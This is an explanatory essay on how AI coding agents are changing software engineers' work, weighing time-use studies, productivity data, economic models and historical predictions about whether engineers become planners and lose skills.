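# Will AI-Written Code Turn Software Engineers into Planners, and What Skills Could They Lose?

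## What software engineers do and what coding agents now do

Software engineering is the work of deciding what a computer program should do, building it, checking it and keeping it running. The field took shape after the "software crisis" of the late 1960s. By then, as Schieferdecker recounts in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), the first complex systems had shown that besides writing code, people had to capture requirements, design a structure, check quality and control changes for as long as the system was in use. Since 2025, a new kind of tool, the coding agent, has taken on a growing share of the code-writing and has begun to do some of the other work as well.

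### The stages of the work

Making a piece of software involves about eight stages. Engineers find out what is needed, usually by talking to the people who will use the program or pay for it. They choose an architecture, meaning how to divide the system into parts and how the parts interact, which is hard to change later. They break the work into tasks and write the code for each one. They test it, mostly by writing small programs that run the code and compare its output with the right answer. Each engineer then submits their change as a pull request, a proposal that a colleague reviews before the change joins the shared code. After releasing the new version to users, engineers operate it. They watch the running system, repair what breaks, and hear from users what they want next, which starts the process again.

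Software engineers spend less of their week writing code than many people assume. *The Work Life of Developers* (Meyer, Barton and colleagues, 2018) used logging software to record the active window every ten seconds on the computers of 20 professional developers at four companies, for about 11 workdays each. Coding took 21% of their time, but that includes reading and navigating code, so writing code alone took less. Email took 14.5% and meetings about 10%. The sample was small. The researchers also could not classify another 12% of the time, which was spent in remote-desktop windows, so the true figure for coding may be somewhat higher.

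Survey results are similar. For *Today was a Good Day*, Meyer, Barr and colleagues collected 5,971 responses from developers at Microsoft. *The Daily Life of Software Engineers during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) reprints the breakdown of their typical workday: coding 17%, meetings 15%, fixing bugs 14%, testing 8%, reviewing colleagues' code 5%, and specification (writing down what the software must do) 3%. The 192 engineers in its own sample, who were working from home, spent 18 to 20% of their time coding. So before AI, engineers spent roughly a fifth of their week coding.

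That holds only for a narrow meaning of "coding", though. The Microsoft figure rises to 39% when bug fixing and testing are included. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) collects estimates that run from 11% to more than 60%, and the highest counts debugging and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does). The 11% comes from *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in the summer of 2024, when many already had AI assistants. In their ideal week, those developers would spend 20% of their time coding and 15% on architecture and design, up from 11% and 6%, and less time on meetings and support tickets.

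None of these studies measured the planning that matters for the argument about AI, which is deciding what to build, which approach to take and what counts as finished. The logging study's "planning" category, at 4.8% of the time, covers editing to-do items and calendar entries. Engineers presumably made the larger decisions during meetings, emails and coding. There is therefore no good baseline for judging whether engineers now plan more than they used to.

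### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, edit code, run commands and act on the results with little human input. These tools distinguish it from earlier assistants. GitHub Copilot, released in 2021, suggested the next line or function while an engineer typed, and the engineer accepted or rejected it. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Bhati, 2026) describes agents as working on a whole project by reading it, changing several files, running the tests and revising.

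*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex, OpenAI's agent, works. The engineer types a request, and a surrounding program called the harness combines it with standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a description of the working folder, then sends the combined text to the model. The model returns either a closing message or a request to use a tool, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the text and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times. The turn ends when the model returns a message with no tool request, and the engineer then has control again.

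*How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, describes how the agent would likely fix failing tests. It would run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The user can then ask for a correction if one is needed. In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's introductory file, the agent adds one and reports back, and the user replies that the diagram lacks the bike shed. That reply starts a new turn, and the model receives it along with the whole earlier exchange.

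A session is a series of such turns. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt set off around ten actions on average, sometimes more than a hundred. The figures exclude agents that run with nobody at the keyboard, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of use, so they describe the more closely supervised work.

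The engineer can stop the agent at any point or type a correction while it works. She can also choose a mode in which it explores the project and proposes a plan without editing any source files, or make it ask before every edit and command. In current versions of Claude Code, however, a terminal session normally starts in a mode that does not ask. Instead, a second model reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. In long sessions, the harness has to summarize older messages to save room, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

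Coding agents have improved quickly. METR, an organization that tests AI models, rates a task by how long a human expert needs for it. By March 2026, a model could succeed about half the time on software tasks of roughly twelve hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reported further rapid gains and growing difficulty in measuring them. Agents lag behind on work that calls for judgment. METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that models designed for them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on the research group Epoch AI's own tasks, and none met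 the standard Epoch sets for employees.

### One request and its decisions

If the owner of an online shop asks an engineer to add refunds, that single task involves at least nine decisions of different kinds.

| Kind | Decision | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Are partial refunds allowed? | Whole orders only, or single items too |
| Planning | How long does a customer have? | Fourteen days, thirty days, no limit |
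| Planning | Who approves a refund? | Nobody, or a member of staff above a certain sum |
| Planning | What counts as done? | The money goes back; or the money goes back, the accounts and stock agree, and no order can pay out twice |
| Architecture | When does the money move? | At once, while the customer waits, or through a queue |
| Architecture | Where does the record of a refund live? | Inside the order, or in a ledger of its own |
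| Execution | Which files change? | The payment code, the order page, the email templates |
| Execution | Which functions does the code need? | An extension of the existing payment function, or a new one |
| Execution | Which tests should run? | A full refund, a partial one, a second request for the same order |

The division into planning and execution follows Anthropic's session study, in which people made most of the planning decisions and the agent made most of the execution decisions. The study has no separate category for architecture. Most architectural decisions would probably fall under "which approach to take", so Anthropic's planning figures mix product questions, such as partial refunds, with technical ones, such as the queue.

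The queue is a good example of why the difference matters. Refunding at once is simpler, and the customer sees the result immediately, but the refund fails if the payment company's system is down. A queue is a waiting list that a separate program works through, so the program can try again after an outage. But if the payment company sends the money and its reply gets lost, the program tries again and pays twice, unless the engineer gave each refund an identifying number that the payment company can recognize. The choice also becomes harder to reverse once the emails, the accounts and the customer-service screen all expect a refund to have a "pending" state, because each of them would have to be changed.

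If an engineer types only "add refunds", every decision in the table still has to be made. For example, the agent's code will either allow partial refunds or not, and she will find out which when she reads the change or when a customer complains.

### Two predictions and three kinds of deskilling

One common prediction is that engineers will hand over the tasks at the bottom of that table and keep those at the top. Bhati writes that the developer's role is moving from producing to orchestrating, reviewing and directing, closer to a senior engineer's job than to that of someone who writes code all day. Schieferdecker expects value to shift from manual coding toward stating intentions, designing architecture, setting quality goals and verifying results. Neither measured how engineers spend their time. Bhati's source for the senior-engineer comparison is Anthropic's product page for Claude Code,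 and Schieferdecker's chapter is an argument about how software production is changing. Both also give a reason to doubt the prediction, since engineers who move up to planning may find agents already doing some of it. In Bhati's table of the stages under agents, the agent drafts the specification and proposes the designs, and the human selects. Schieferdecker describes agents that analyze requirements and generate plans.

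The other prediction is that engineers will lose their skills through delegation, handing a task or a decision to an agent. These would include the skills they need for supervision, which means directing the agent's work, watching it, checking the result and correcting it. People call this deskilling, but they use the word for three different things that need different evidence.

Beginners who rely on coding agents may never develop some skills. For example, a beginner who has always had an agent write payment code may not learn that retrying a payment request can send the money twice. To test whether this happens, researchers have to randomly assign beginners to learn with or without an agent, then test all of them without one. The work beginners produce with an agent is poor evidence of their skill, because the agent may have done all of it.

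Skill decay is the loss of an ability an engineer once had. For example, she might miss a double-refund bug that she would have caught five years ago. A single test can't establish decay, because a low score could mean that she forgot the skill or that she never had it. A study of decay has to test the same experienced engineers without AI help before and after a long period of delegating, and compare them with colleagues who kept writing code by hand.

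A skill can also stay intact while its market value falls. An engineer may still spot a double refund, but employers stop paying extra for that skill, perhaps because the agent catches the error too. Skill tests can't detect this change, so the evidence has to come from wages, hiring, and comparisons of who succeeds with the tools. Anthropic's session data give an early hint about who succeeds. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a model judged that the user had got what they wanted and there was hard evidence for it, such as passing tests. Among sessions that changed code, people in software occupations had verified successes 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Knowledge of the task made a bigger difference. Across all sessions, users who looked like novices at their task had verified successes 15% of the time, against 28 to 33% for those rated intermediate or better.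 An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules her script must enforce counts as an expert on this scale.

This tentative evidence is weaker than the sample size makes it look. Models rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, so a smooth session may have made its user look more expert. Anthropic also could not observe whether anyone used the code afterwards. Session logs contain no wage data, so the finding that people without a coding background succeed nearly as often does not yet show that employers will pay less for that background.

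## Why cheaper code could push engineers toward planning

The argument that engineers will become planners comes from economics. A job is a bundle of tasks, and when a machine makes one of them cheap, the worker's time moves to the others. Those tasks can also become more valuable if they now limit how much the worker produces. *From Stonemasons to Carpenters* (Hilton, 2026) illustrates this with Hilton's grandfather, a carpenter who built concrete bridges in California. His crew spent most of its time on the wooden forms that shaped the concrete. Hilton expects software developers to stop writing code line by line and instead build the tests, documentation and guardrails that shape it, with system design taking up most of the job.

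Whether engineers do end up planning more depends on what happens to all their other tasks, which a small example makes clear.

### A ten-hour feature

Suppose a feature takes an engineer ten hours: three of coding, one and a half of review, two and a half of planning, and three of everything else, such as meetings and email. These numbers are invented. Three hours of coding is plausible given the Microsoft survey, but the planning figure is a guess.

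| Hours per feature | Before agents | Coding ten times faster | Review time also doubles | Agents also halve planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Review | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Planning | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Other | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 7.55 |
| Planning's share | 25% | 34% | 28% | 17% |
| Review's share | 15% | 21% | 34% | 40% |

When coding becomes ten times faster, planning rises from 25% to 34% of the engineer's time, even though she spends just as long planning each feature as before. But agents produce a lot of code that somebody has to review. If review time doubles, planning falls to 28% of her time and review rises to 34%, so she spends more time reviewing than planning. If agents also halve her planning time, planning falls to 17%, below the original 25%.

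Once review has doubled, cutting planning from 2.5 hours to 2.1 is enough to cancel the shift and return planning's share to 25%. So the prediction depends on who does the planning, and in this example it fails if agents take over even a sixth of it.

The shift toward planning also depends on how much software people want. In a 40-hour week, the engineer used to finish four features and spend ten hours planning them. With faster coding and no extra review, she could finish about five and a half and plan for nearly 14 hours. If her company only wants four, she still plans for ten hours and has almost 11 hours free, which the company may fill with other work or stop paying for. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. Gans writes in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that this can happen, but the job can also shrink, with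 fewer people doing it.

Another weakness of the example is that it treats planning and coding as separate blocks of time, when engineers do some of their planning while they code. An engineer may not realize that a retried payment can go out twice until she writes the retry code. If an agent writes that code, she loses that chance to notice the problem.

### Whether the remaining work gains value

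Engineers who spend more time planning will not necessarily earn more. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that automation's effect on wages depends on whether it removes the more or the less expert part of a job. They compare two office jobs that computers changed heavily between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost routine work such as recording transactions and kept the problem-solving. Their average real wage rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour, while their number in the US fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, such as computing prices, and kept the counting and stocking. Their wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43, and their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, because more people could now do the job. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations.

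The effect on software engineers therefore depends largely on whether coding was the hard part of their work. If architecture and product decisions were always harder, engineers who keep that work resemble the accounting clerks. If the ability to write code was mainly what kept other people out, engineers resemble the inventory clerks, and an accountant who can now get a working Python script from an agent is one of the new entrants. The answer may differ among engineers, and Autor and Thompson's data can't show which comparison fits because they end in 2018.

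Their theory also assumes that each worker in an occupation does all of its remaining tasks, but companies can divide those tasks among different workers. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that AI's effect on an occupation depends partly on how costly it is to split up its tasks. A company might give the question of partial refunds to a product manager and leave the engineer with the review. Planning would then become more valuable, but the engineer would not be doing it.

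### Weak links

The economic case for planning is strongest where tasks depend on each other. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model multiplies the quality of each task to get the quality of the result. If four people each do their part of a refund feature 90% well, the result is only 66% as good as it could be. Making the coding perfect raises that to just 73%, because the other three parts now limit the result.

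Gans and Goldfarb add in *O-Ring Automation* that a worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, she can use the freed hours to do her remaining tasks better. For the ten-hour feature, the engineer would spend some of her 2.7 saved hours thinking harder about refunds, and planning time per feature would go up.

If people work through code at a fixed speed, producing it faster mostly adds to their backlog. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work under a developer's supervision, and agents that work on a task independently and then submit a pull request. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who was about equally active on the same date a year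 earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI in a given week may be using it privately. The table gives the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software for its users.

| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
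| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink almost steadily from lines of code to releases. Lines of code are a poor measure because agents write wordy code, but this affects commits and pull requests less.

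People who cite the study often mix these columns. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for MIT's business school, compares a 180% rise in coding activity with a 30% rise in releases. The 180% counts commits from all three generations, but the 30% covers only autocomplete and supervised agents, because autonomous agents can't publish a release themselves. For supervised agents alone, coding activity rose 109% and releases rose 20%. The 20% is an average across tools with very different results. Releases rose 29% among adopters of Claude Code and hardly at all among adopters of GitHub's and OpenAI's supervised agents. Demirer and his coauthors can't tell whether the tools or their users explain that gap.

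The study was not randomized, so some of the increase in commits could come from developers adopting a tool just as they start a busy period. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23%, far less than the 109% for supervised agents. The study covers only public projects and adoption up to December 2025, so it misses most corporate software and all models released since.

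Demirer and colleagues also fitted a simple model in which each stage combines the output of the stage below with human effort. The model's elasticity of substitution measures how easily more code can make up for scarce human effort. At zero, more code doesn't help at all, just as extra wheels don't help a factory that is short of car bodies. At one or above, enough code can always make up for the shortage. They estimate the elasticity at 0.25, close to the car factory case. With their numbers, if output at one stage grows by a factor A, output at the next stage grows by a factor of (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3). Even if A were infinite, the first term would vanish and output at the next stage would grow by only 59%.

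Applying the formula five times converts autocomplete's 228% rise in lines of code into a rise of about 9% in releases, close to the measured 10%. An infinite supply of free lines would raise releases by about 9.5% in total. So in this model, by 2022, tools that only write code faster could add almost nothing more to releases.

The calculation assumes that people don't move their effort from one stage to another. But an engineer who saves time on coding can review or plan more, as the prediction about planning assumes, so the real ceiling should be higher. Agents also did better at the middle stages than the model predicted, because they do part of the work there too. Demirer and his coauthors conclude that the bottleneck is moving up the chain as the tools improve.

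The study doesn't measure planning, so it can't show that planning is the bottleneck. Its stages begin with lines of code, after someone has decided what to build. The paper suggests that architecture and feature ideas could be extra stages, in which AI proposes and a person chooses, but it has no data on them. There is good evidence that something other than writing code holds back releases, but the time could be going to review, testing, coordination or planning.

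App store data are tentative evidence that good decisions about what to build may be scarce. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps collected in their first three months stayed flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Developers may be building things nobody wants, but the data also fit the possibility that people only have so much attention for apps, however good they are.

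### Which work stays with people

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, give the best-known argument that the human stages will last. The two Princeton computer scientists compare software work to a sandwich. The top layer is deciding, which covers framing the problem, specifying and planning. The middle is execution, in which they include design as well as implementation. The bottom is delivery, which includes testing, integration and maintenance. They argue that AI has shrunk the middle layer, but that the outer layers resist automation for reasons that better models won't remove. They cite the GitHub study as evidence, though they combine an eightfold rise in lines of code, which comes from supervised agents, with a 30% rise in releases, which also includes autocomplete.

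They argue that the deciding layer requires knowledge of users, markets, the organization's priorities and sometimes the law. They accept that agents will take over more decisions, but they expect people to move on to harder ones, because a decision that every company can hand to AI gives none of them an advantage. They see no limit to this, since software keeps getting more complex. This is plausible but difficult to test, because any decision that agents learn to make can count as one that people have moved beyond. The argument also requires harder decisions to appear at least as fast as agents learn to make the old ones, and in large enough numbers to occupy today's engineers.

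Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons why engineers will stay involved in the delivery layer. The weaker one is that today's AI is too unreliable for teams to ship important code they haven't tested and understood, which will matter less as agents improve. The stronger one is accountability, because somebody has to answer for the software, and societies can insist on that through law and professional norms. Accountability may well keep a person involved, but it doesn't determine how many hours she spends on the work. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, whose main job is to supervise the machine, so the work they describe is more supervision than planning.

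In *We are all Product Engineers now*, Laurie Voss (2026), a co-founder of npm, a service programmers use to share code, starts from the opposite assumption, that agents will take over the entire development process. Voss says the cost of writing code has already collapsed, and that the costs of review and maintenance will be next, followed by those of releasing software and scaling it up for more users. Voss calls three tasks "possibly safe": deciding what to build, defining what counts as good, and, with the least confidence, making the software a pleasure to use. As evidence for the trend, Voss cites tests where agents fix real bugs, on which the best models went from about 50% to about 95% in two years.

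In a passage that the developer Willison (2026) reposted on his weblog, Voss argues that finding out what people want has to be done again for each piece of software, so it becomes the whole job as the amount of software grows. In the ten-hour example, if coding, review and all the other work become ten times faster and planning takes as long as before, a feature takes 3.25 hours and planning's share rises from 25% to 77%. If agents also halved planning time, its share would still be 63%. It would return to 25% only if planning also became ten times faster, and the feature would then take one hour.

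An engineer in that world finishes about 12 features a week instead of four. Voss must therefore also assume there is no practical limit to how much software people need. In support, Voss points to the poor websites of dentists, schools and government departments that can't afford better. The flat app-store figures are evidence against this assumption for consumer apps, but they don't cover companies' internal software, where Narayanan and Kapoor also expect demand to grow.

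The two essays disagree mostly about review and maintenance, and agree that people will still decide what to build. Their grounds for agreeing are weak. Voss has not seen anyone use an agent to work out what customers want, but that may just mean few people have tried. Agents already draft plans and specifications, and how well they do it matters more to the prediction than how fast they write code.

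Companies might also give planning to agents even where people do it better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps and shows that it can be cheapest to let AI do a whole run of neighboring steps, including some that people do better. This fits existing data, in which AI is more likely to perform a step if it also performs the steps next to it. In software, agents would likely take over architecture decisions this way. An agent already reading the project and writing the refund code can choose between a queue and an immediate payment as it goes, and stopping for the engineer's opinion takes time. Asking customers whether they want partial refunds is further from the code, so it would probably stay with people for longer.

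The three forecasts differ on what planning involves. Hilton expects system design to dominate the engineer's job, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor put design in the layer of work that AI is shrinking, and Voss's list of costs doesn't include architecture. An engineer who studies architecture to prepare for planning is following Hilton's forecast. If Voss is right, the engineer should be interviewing users instead.

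### Earlier predictions of the end of programming

Predictions like these are nearly as old as programming. In 1954, the IBM team designing FORTRAN, a language that let scientists write formulas instead of machine instructions, predicted that it would virtually eliminate coding and debugging. The first FORTRAN compiler, released in 1957, did most of the translation into machine instructions that programmers had done by hand. But programmers still had to debug, and demand for programs grew so much that US employment of programmers went from almost nothing around 1950 to millions today, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. COBOL, which followed a few years later, used English words partly so that managers could read the programs, but professionals still ended up writing them.

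In the early 1980s, people placed the same hope in fourth-generation languages, in which a user describes the result she wants, such as a list of overdue invoices, and the computer works out the steps. James Martin, an influential consultant, called his book on the subject *Application Development Without Programmers*. Office workers used these languages to produce their own reports, but professionals still built the larger systems. SQL, the query language most associated with this idea, became another language that software engineers had to know.

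CASE (computer-aided software engineering) tools came closest to the current prediction. In the late 1980s, their vendors promised that analysts would diagram a system's data and processes and the tools would generate the code, which would have made planning the whole job. Many companies bought them, but the enthusiasm had largely faded by the mid-1990s. A diagram detailed enough to produce a working program took about as much effort as writing the program, and once someone had edited the generated code by hand, it no longer matched the diagram.

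Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, explained in 1986 why such tools would disappoint. His essay *No Silver Bullet* separated the accidental difficulties of software, such as clumsy languages, from the essential difficulty of working out exactly what a program should do. Better tools remove only the accidental part. Even removing all of it can't make engineers ten times as productive unless it is more than nine-tenths of the work. In the ten-hour example, instant coding would make the engineer 1.4 times as productive.

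This history is good evidence that cheaper code doesn't make programmers unnecessary, but weaker evidence that it turns them into planners. After FORTRAN, most programmers kept writing code in a more convenient language, and no surveys from the 1950s show whether they also planned more. The work of carrying out other people's designs did decline. US labor statistics have counted programmers, who mostly do this work, separately from software engineers for more than twenty years. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the number of programmers has been shrinking and that they earn much less than software engineers.

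The comparison also fails in an important way, because the earlier tools needed a person to make the decisions first. A compiler starts from a precise text and translates it predictably, so the same program with the same settings gives the same result. A database may be able to run an SQL query for overdue invoices in several ways, but each returns the same invoices, so the user never has to care which one it used. Planning stayed with people who used FORTRAN, fourth-generation languages and CASE tools because the tools couldn't work without it.

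A coding agent works from an imprecise request and fills in the missing details itself. If an engineer types "add refunds" twice, the agent may write code that allows partial refunds the first time and only full refunds the second. Earlier tools couldn't make decisions that people had left open, so their failures are a poor guide to what agents will do. Engineers could trust the compiler without reading its output because the source code settled what the program should do. A request like "add refunds" doesn't settle that, so engineers can't stop reading the agent's code for the same reason.

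## How engineers' work has changed so far

Repeating the 2018 logging study with engineers who use agents would be the most direct way to learn what engineers do with the time they no longer spend writing code. So far, researchers have instead counted actions on GitHub, timed developers on tasks with and without AI, analyzed one company's records and asked engineers how their work has changed. These methods have different weaknesses, so findings that several of them share deserve the most trust.

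### Before agents

When GitHub began charging for Copilot in June 2022, it kept the tool free for some maintainers of popular open-source projects, the people who look after a project and decide which outside contributions to accept. GitHub chose them by ranking projects with an undisclosed formula and setting a cutoff. Maintainers just on either side of the cutoff should be similar except for their free access. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) compares these two groups over two years, using the public activity of about 50,000 maintainers.

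They sorted each maintainer's actions into coding, such as saving changes or submitting a pull request, and project management, such as answering bug reports, organizing a roadmap and reviewing other people's pull requests. Among maintainers who qualified for free Copilot, coding's share of all actions was 5.4 percentage points higher, and project management's share, normally about 40%, was 10 points lower. These maintainers also worked more independently, adding more code to projects directly and submitting slightly fewer pull requests for others to accept.

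Maintainers did more of the work that had become easier, whereas the weak-links argument implies they would put more effort into discussing new features and long-term goals, which Hoffmann and colleagues count as project management. One likely reason is that many maintainers are volunteers who prefer coding and can spend the time they save as they like. Employed engineers have less choice, although the effects were similar for maintainers who used a company email address.

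The direction of this result is more credible than its size. Qualifying for free access raised the share of maintainers who ever used Copilot by only about 6 points. If Copilot alone caused the 10-point drop in project management, each additional user's share of project management would have had to fall by more than 100 points, which is impossible. Two other statistical methods gave the same direction. The result also measures actions rather than hours, and one careful review can take as long as many small code changes. GitHub, which sells Copilot, helped to fund the study and supplied the usage data.

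In a randomized trial in early 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks on their own open-source projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. METR (2026) reports in a later update that they took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. After the trial, the developers estimated that AI had saved them about 20% of their time. Their mistake is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask engineers how AI has changed their work.

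METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, the original developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real gain is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

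The second trial also showed that agents had changed the work in ways that task times don't capture. Some developers chose different kinds of tasks because agents were good at them. Others worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, so they struggled to say how long either task had taken. Partly for this reason, METR (2026) asked the 349 technical workers it surveyed between February and April 2026 how much more value they created with AI, as well as how much faster they worked.

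### From writing code to checking it

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers who used AI tools in two rounds, in October 2024 and April 2025. The first round had 158 eligible participants and the second had 101, with 95 people in both. Participants rated how AI had changed the time they spent on each of six tasks, from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more). In the second round, 82% said they spent less time writing code and only 2% said more. Among people who rated the tasks in both rounds, the second-round averages were 1.9 for writing code, 2.9 for designing and 3.2 for reviewing code.

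Vella and Blincoe describe the overall change as a shift from creation to verification. They averaged the ratings for designing, writing and refactoring into a creation score, and those for reviewing, testing and debugging into a verification score. The verification score was 0.26 points higher than the creation score in the first round and 0.53 points higher in the second.

Engineers thought they spent about as much time checking code as they would have without AI. Their verification score in the second round was 2.92, just below the midpoint. Verification made up a larger share of their work because they spent much less time on creation. The change between rounds was modest, and it was statistically significant for the gap between the two scores but not for any single task.

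If engineers write less code and do about as much of everything else, some of their time must have gone elsewhere. Vella and Blincoe suggest that part of it went to directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting its errors. They call this supervisory engineering work, and their six tasks didn't cover it. For the refund feature, an engineer might tell the AI that a refund can't exceed the original payment, read the code it returns, notice that a retry could pay the customer twice, and ask for a fix. She may not think of this as "reviewing" or "testing", because she does it before the code is finished.

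This idea is more an interpretation than a measurement, because it comes from written answers that one of the two researchers categorized. Some participants said they now did more "design" or "higher-level thinking", but the work they described was mostly instructing the assistant and deciding which of its suggestions to keep. One participant wrote that the job was now "Mostly reading the code and directing AI on the right way". So engineers may say they have moved up to planning when they mostly supervise the assistant.

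Other research suggests that supervising AI can take a lot of time. Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, cite a study by Mozannar and colleagues in which programmers spent 22.4% of their session verifying Copilot's suggestions. Work that existed only because of the assistant, including that verification, took 51.5% of the session.

The survey by Vella and Blincoe has several weaknesses. It covered only people who still used AI tools, so it missed anyone who had tried them and given up. About 41% of the first-round participants lived in New Zealand. The most common tools were Copilot and ChatGPT, and the second round took place before most engineers had agents that could work alone for long. The answers are also self-reported, and developers in the early-2025 trial misjudged their own speed. Still, misjudgment alone seems unlikely to explain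 a split of 82% to 2%, so the drop in writing code is probably real. The smaller differences between the other tasks are much less certain.

### A company told to double its output

Company records avoid the problem of self-reports. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a mid-sized business software company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company set no limit on spending for AI coding tools.

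The company reached its target in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. The announcement itself had little effect. Developers submitted about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and the gain grew as they used it more.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
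| Days per month on which a developer was active | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

He and colleagues attribute only part of the doubling to developers' own use of AI. They compared the change in each developer's output with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same, and found about a 1.5-fold increase. The rest came in early 2026 for everyone at once, so it could reflect better models, automated review or something unrelated to AI. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how heavily, so some heavy users may have been more productive anyway. The company was unusually well suited to AI, and He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

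Engineers can reach a target like this without doing more work by splitting one change into several pull requests. That doesn't seem to have happened here, because the typical pull request got larger. The extra pull requests were also not mainly routine maintenance. At April 2026 levels of AI use, the model implies 2.1 times as many pull requests for features and 2.6 times as many for bug fixes, compared with 1.8 times overall. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. It is unclear whether the additional fixes repaired old defects or new ones that AI had introduced, because He and colleagues had no data from the company's bug tracker.

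So a large part of the time that engineers saved on writing code went into producing more software. Twice as many features must have required more decisions about what to build, but whether engineers, product managers or agents made them can't be identified from the records, which also don't cover design, meetings or mentoring. One result contradicts the idea that people move from coding to higher-level work. Managers had the largest gain when they adopted AI, about 86%, apparently because it let people who had written little code start contributing again.

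Review did not keep up with this growth. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The company coped mostly by using AI to review code, and soon after the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did. Human review also became less thorough. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment.

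The doubled load overstates how much more reviewing people did, because it appears to include pull requests that only an AI reviewed. The table's figures imply that the number of human-reviewed pull requests per reviewer rose by a factor of about 1.6. For pull requests that received a written comment, the factor was only about 1.1.

This complicates the ten-hour example, in which review time per feature doubled. Here, people looked at more pull requests but seem to have looked less closely at many of them, and nobody recorded how long they spent. After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. The extra time could come from more careful reading or from a longer wait for a busy reviewer.

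The lighter review did not cause an obvious drop in quality. Engineers later reversed about the same share of pull requests, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain, so they can't rule out damage that takes longer to appear.

Open-source reviewers report similar pressure. In a survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most respondents said that AI-written submissions had increased the number of pull requests and that low-effort ones from newcomers were a problem. Vella and Blincoe describe a study in which Xu and colleagues found that after Copilot's introduction, the core developers of open-source projects reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less original code. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026)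 cites further research in which Copilot increased both the amount of code contributed to projects and the time needed to coordinate its integration.

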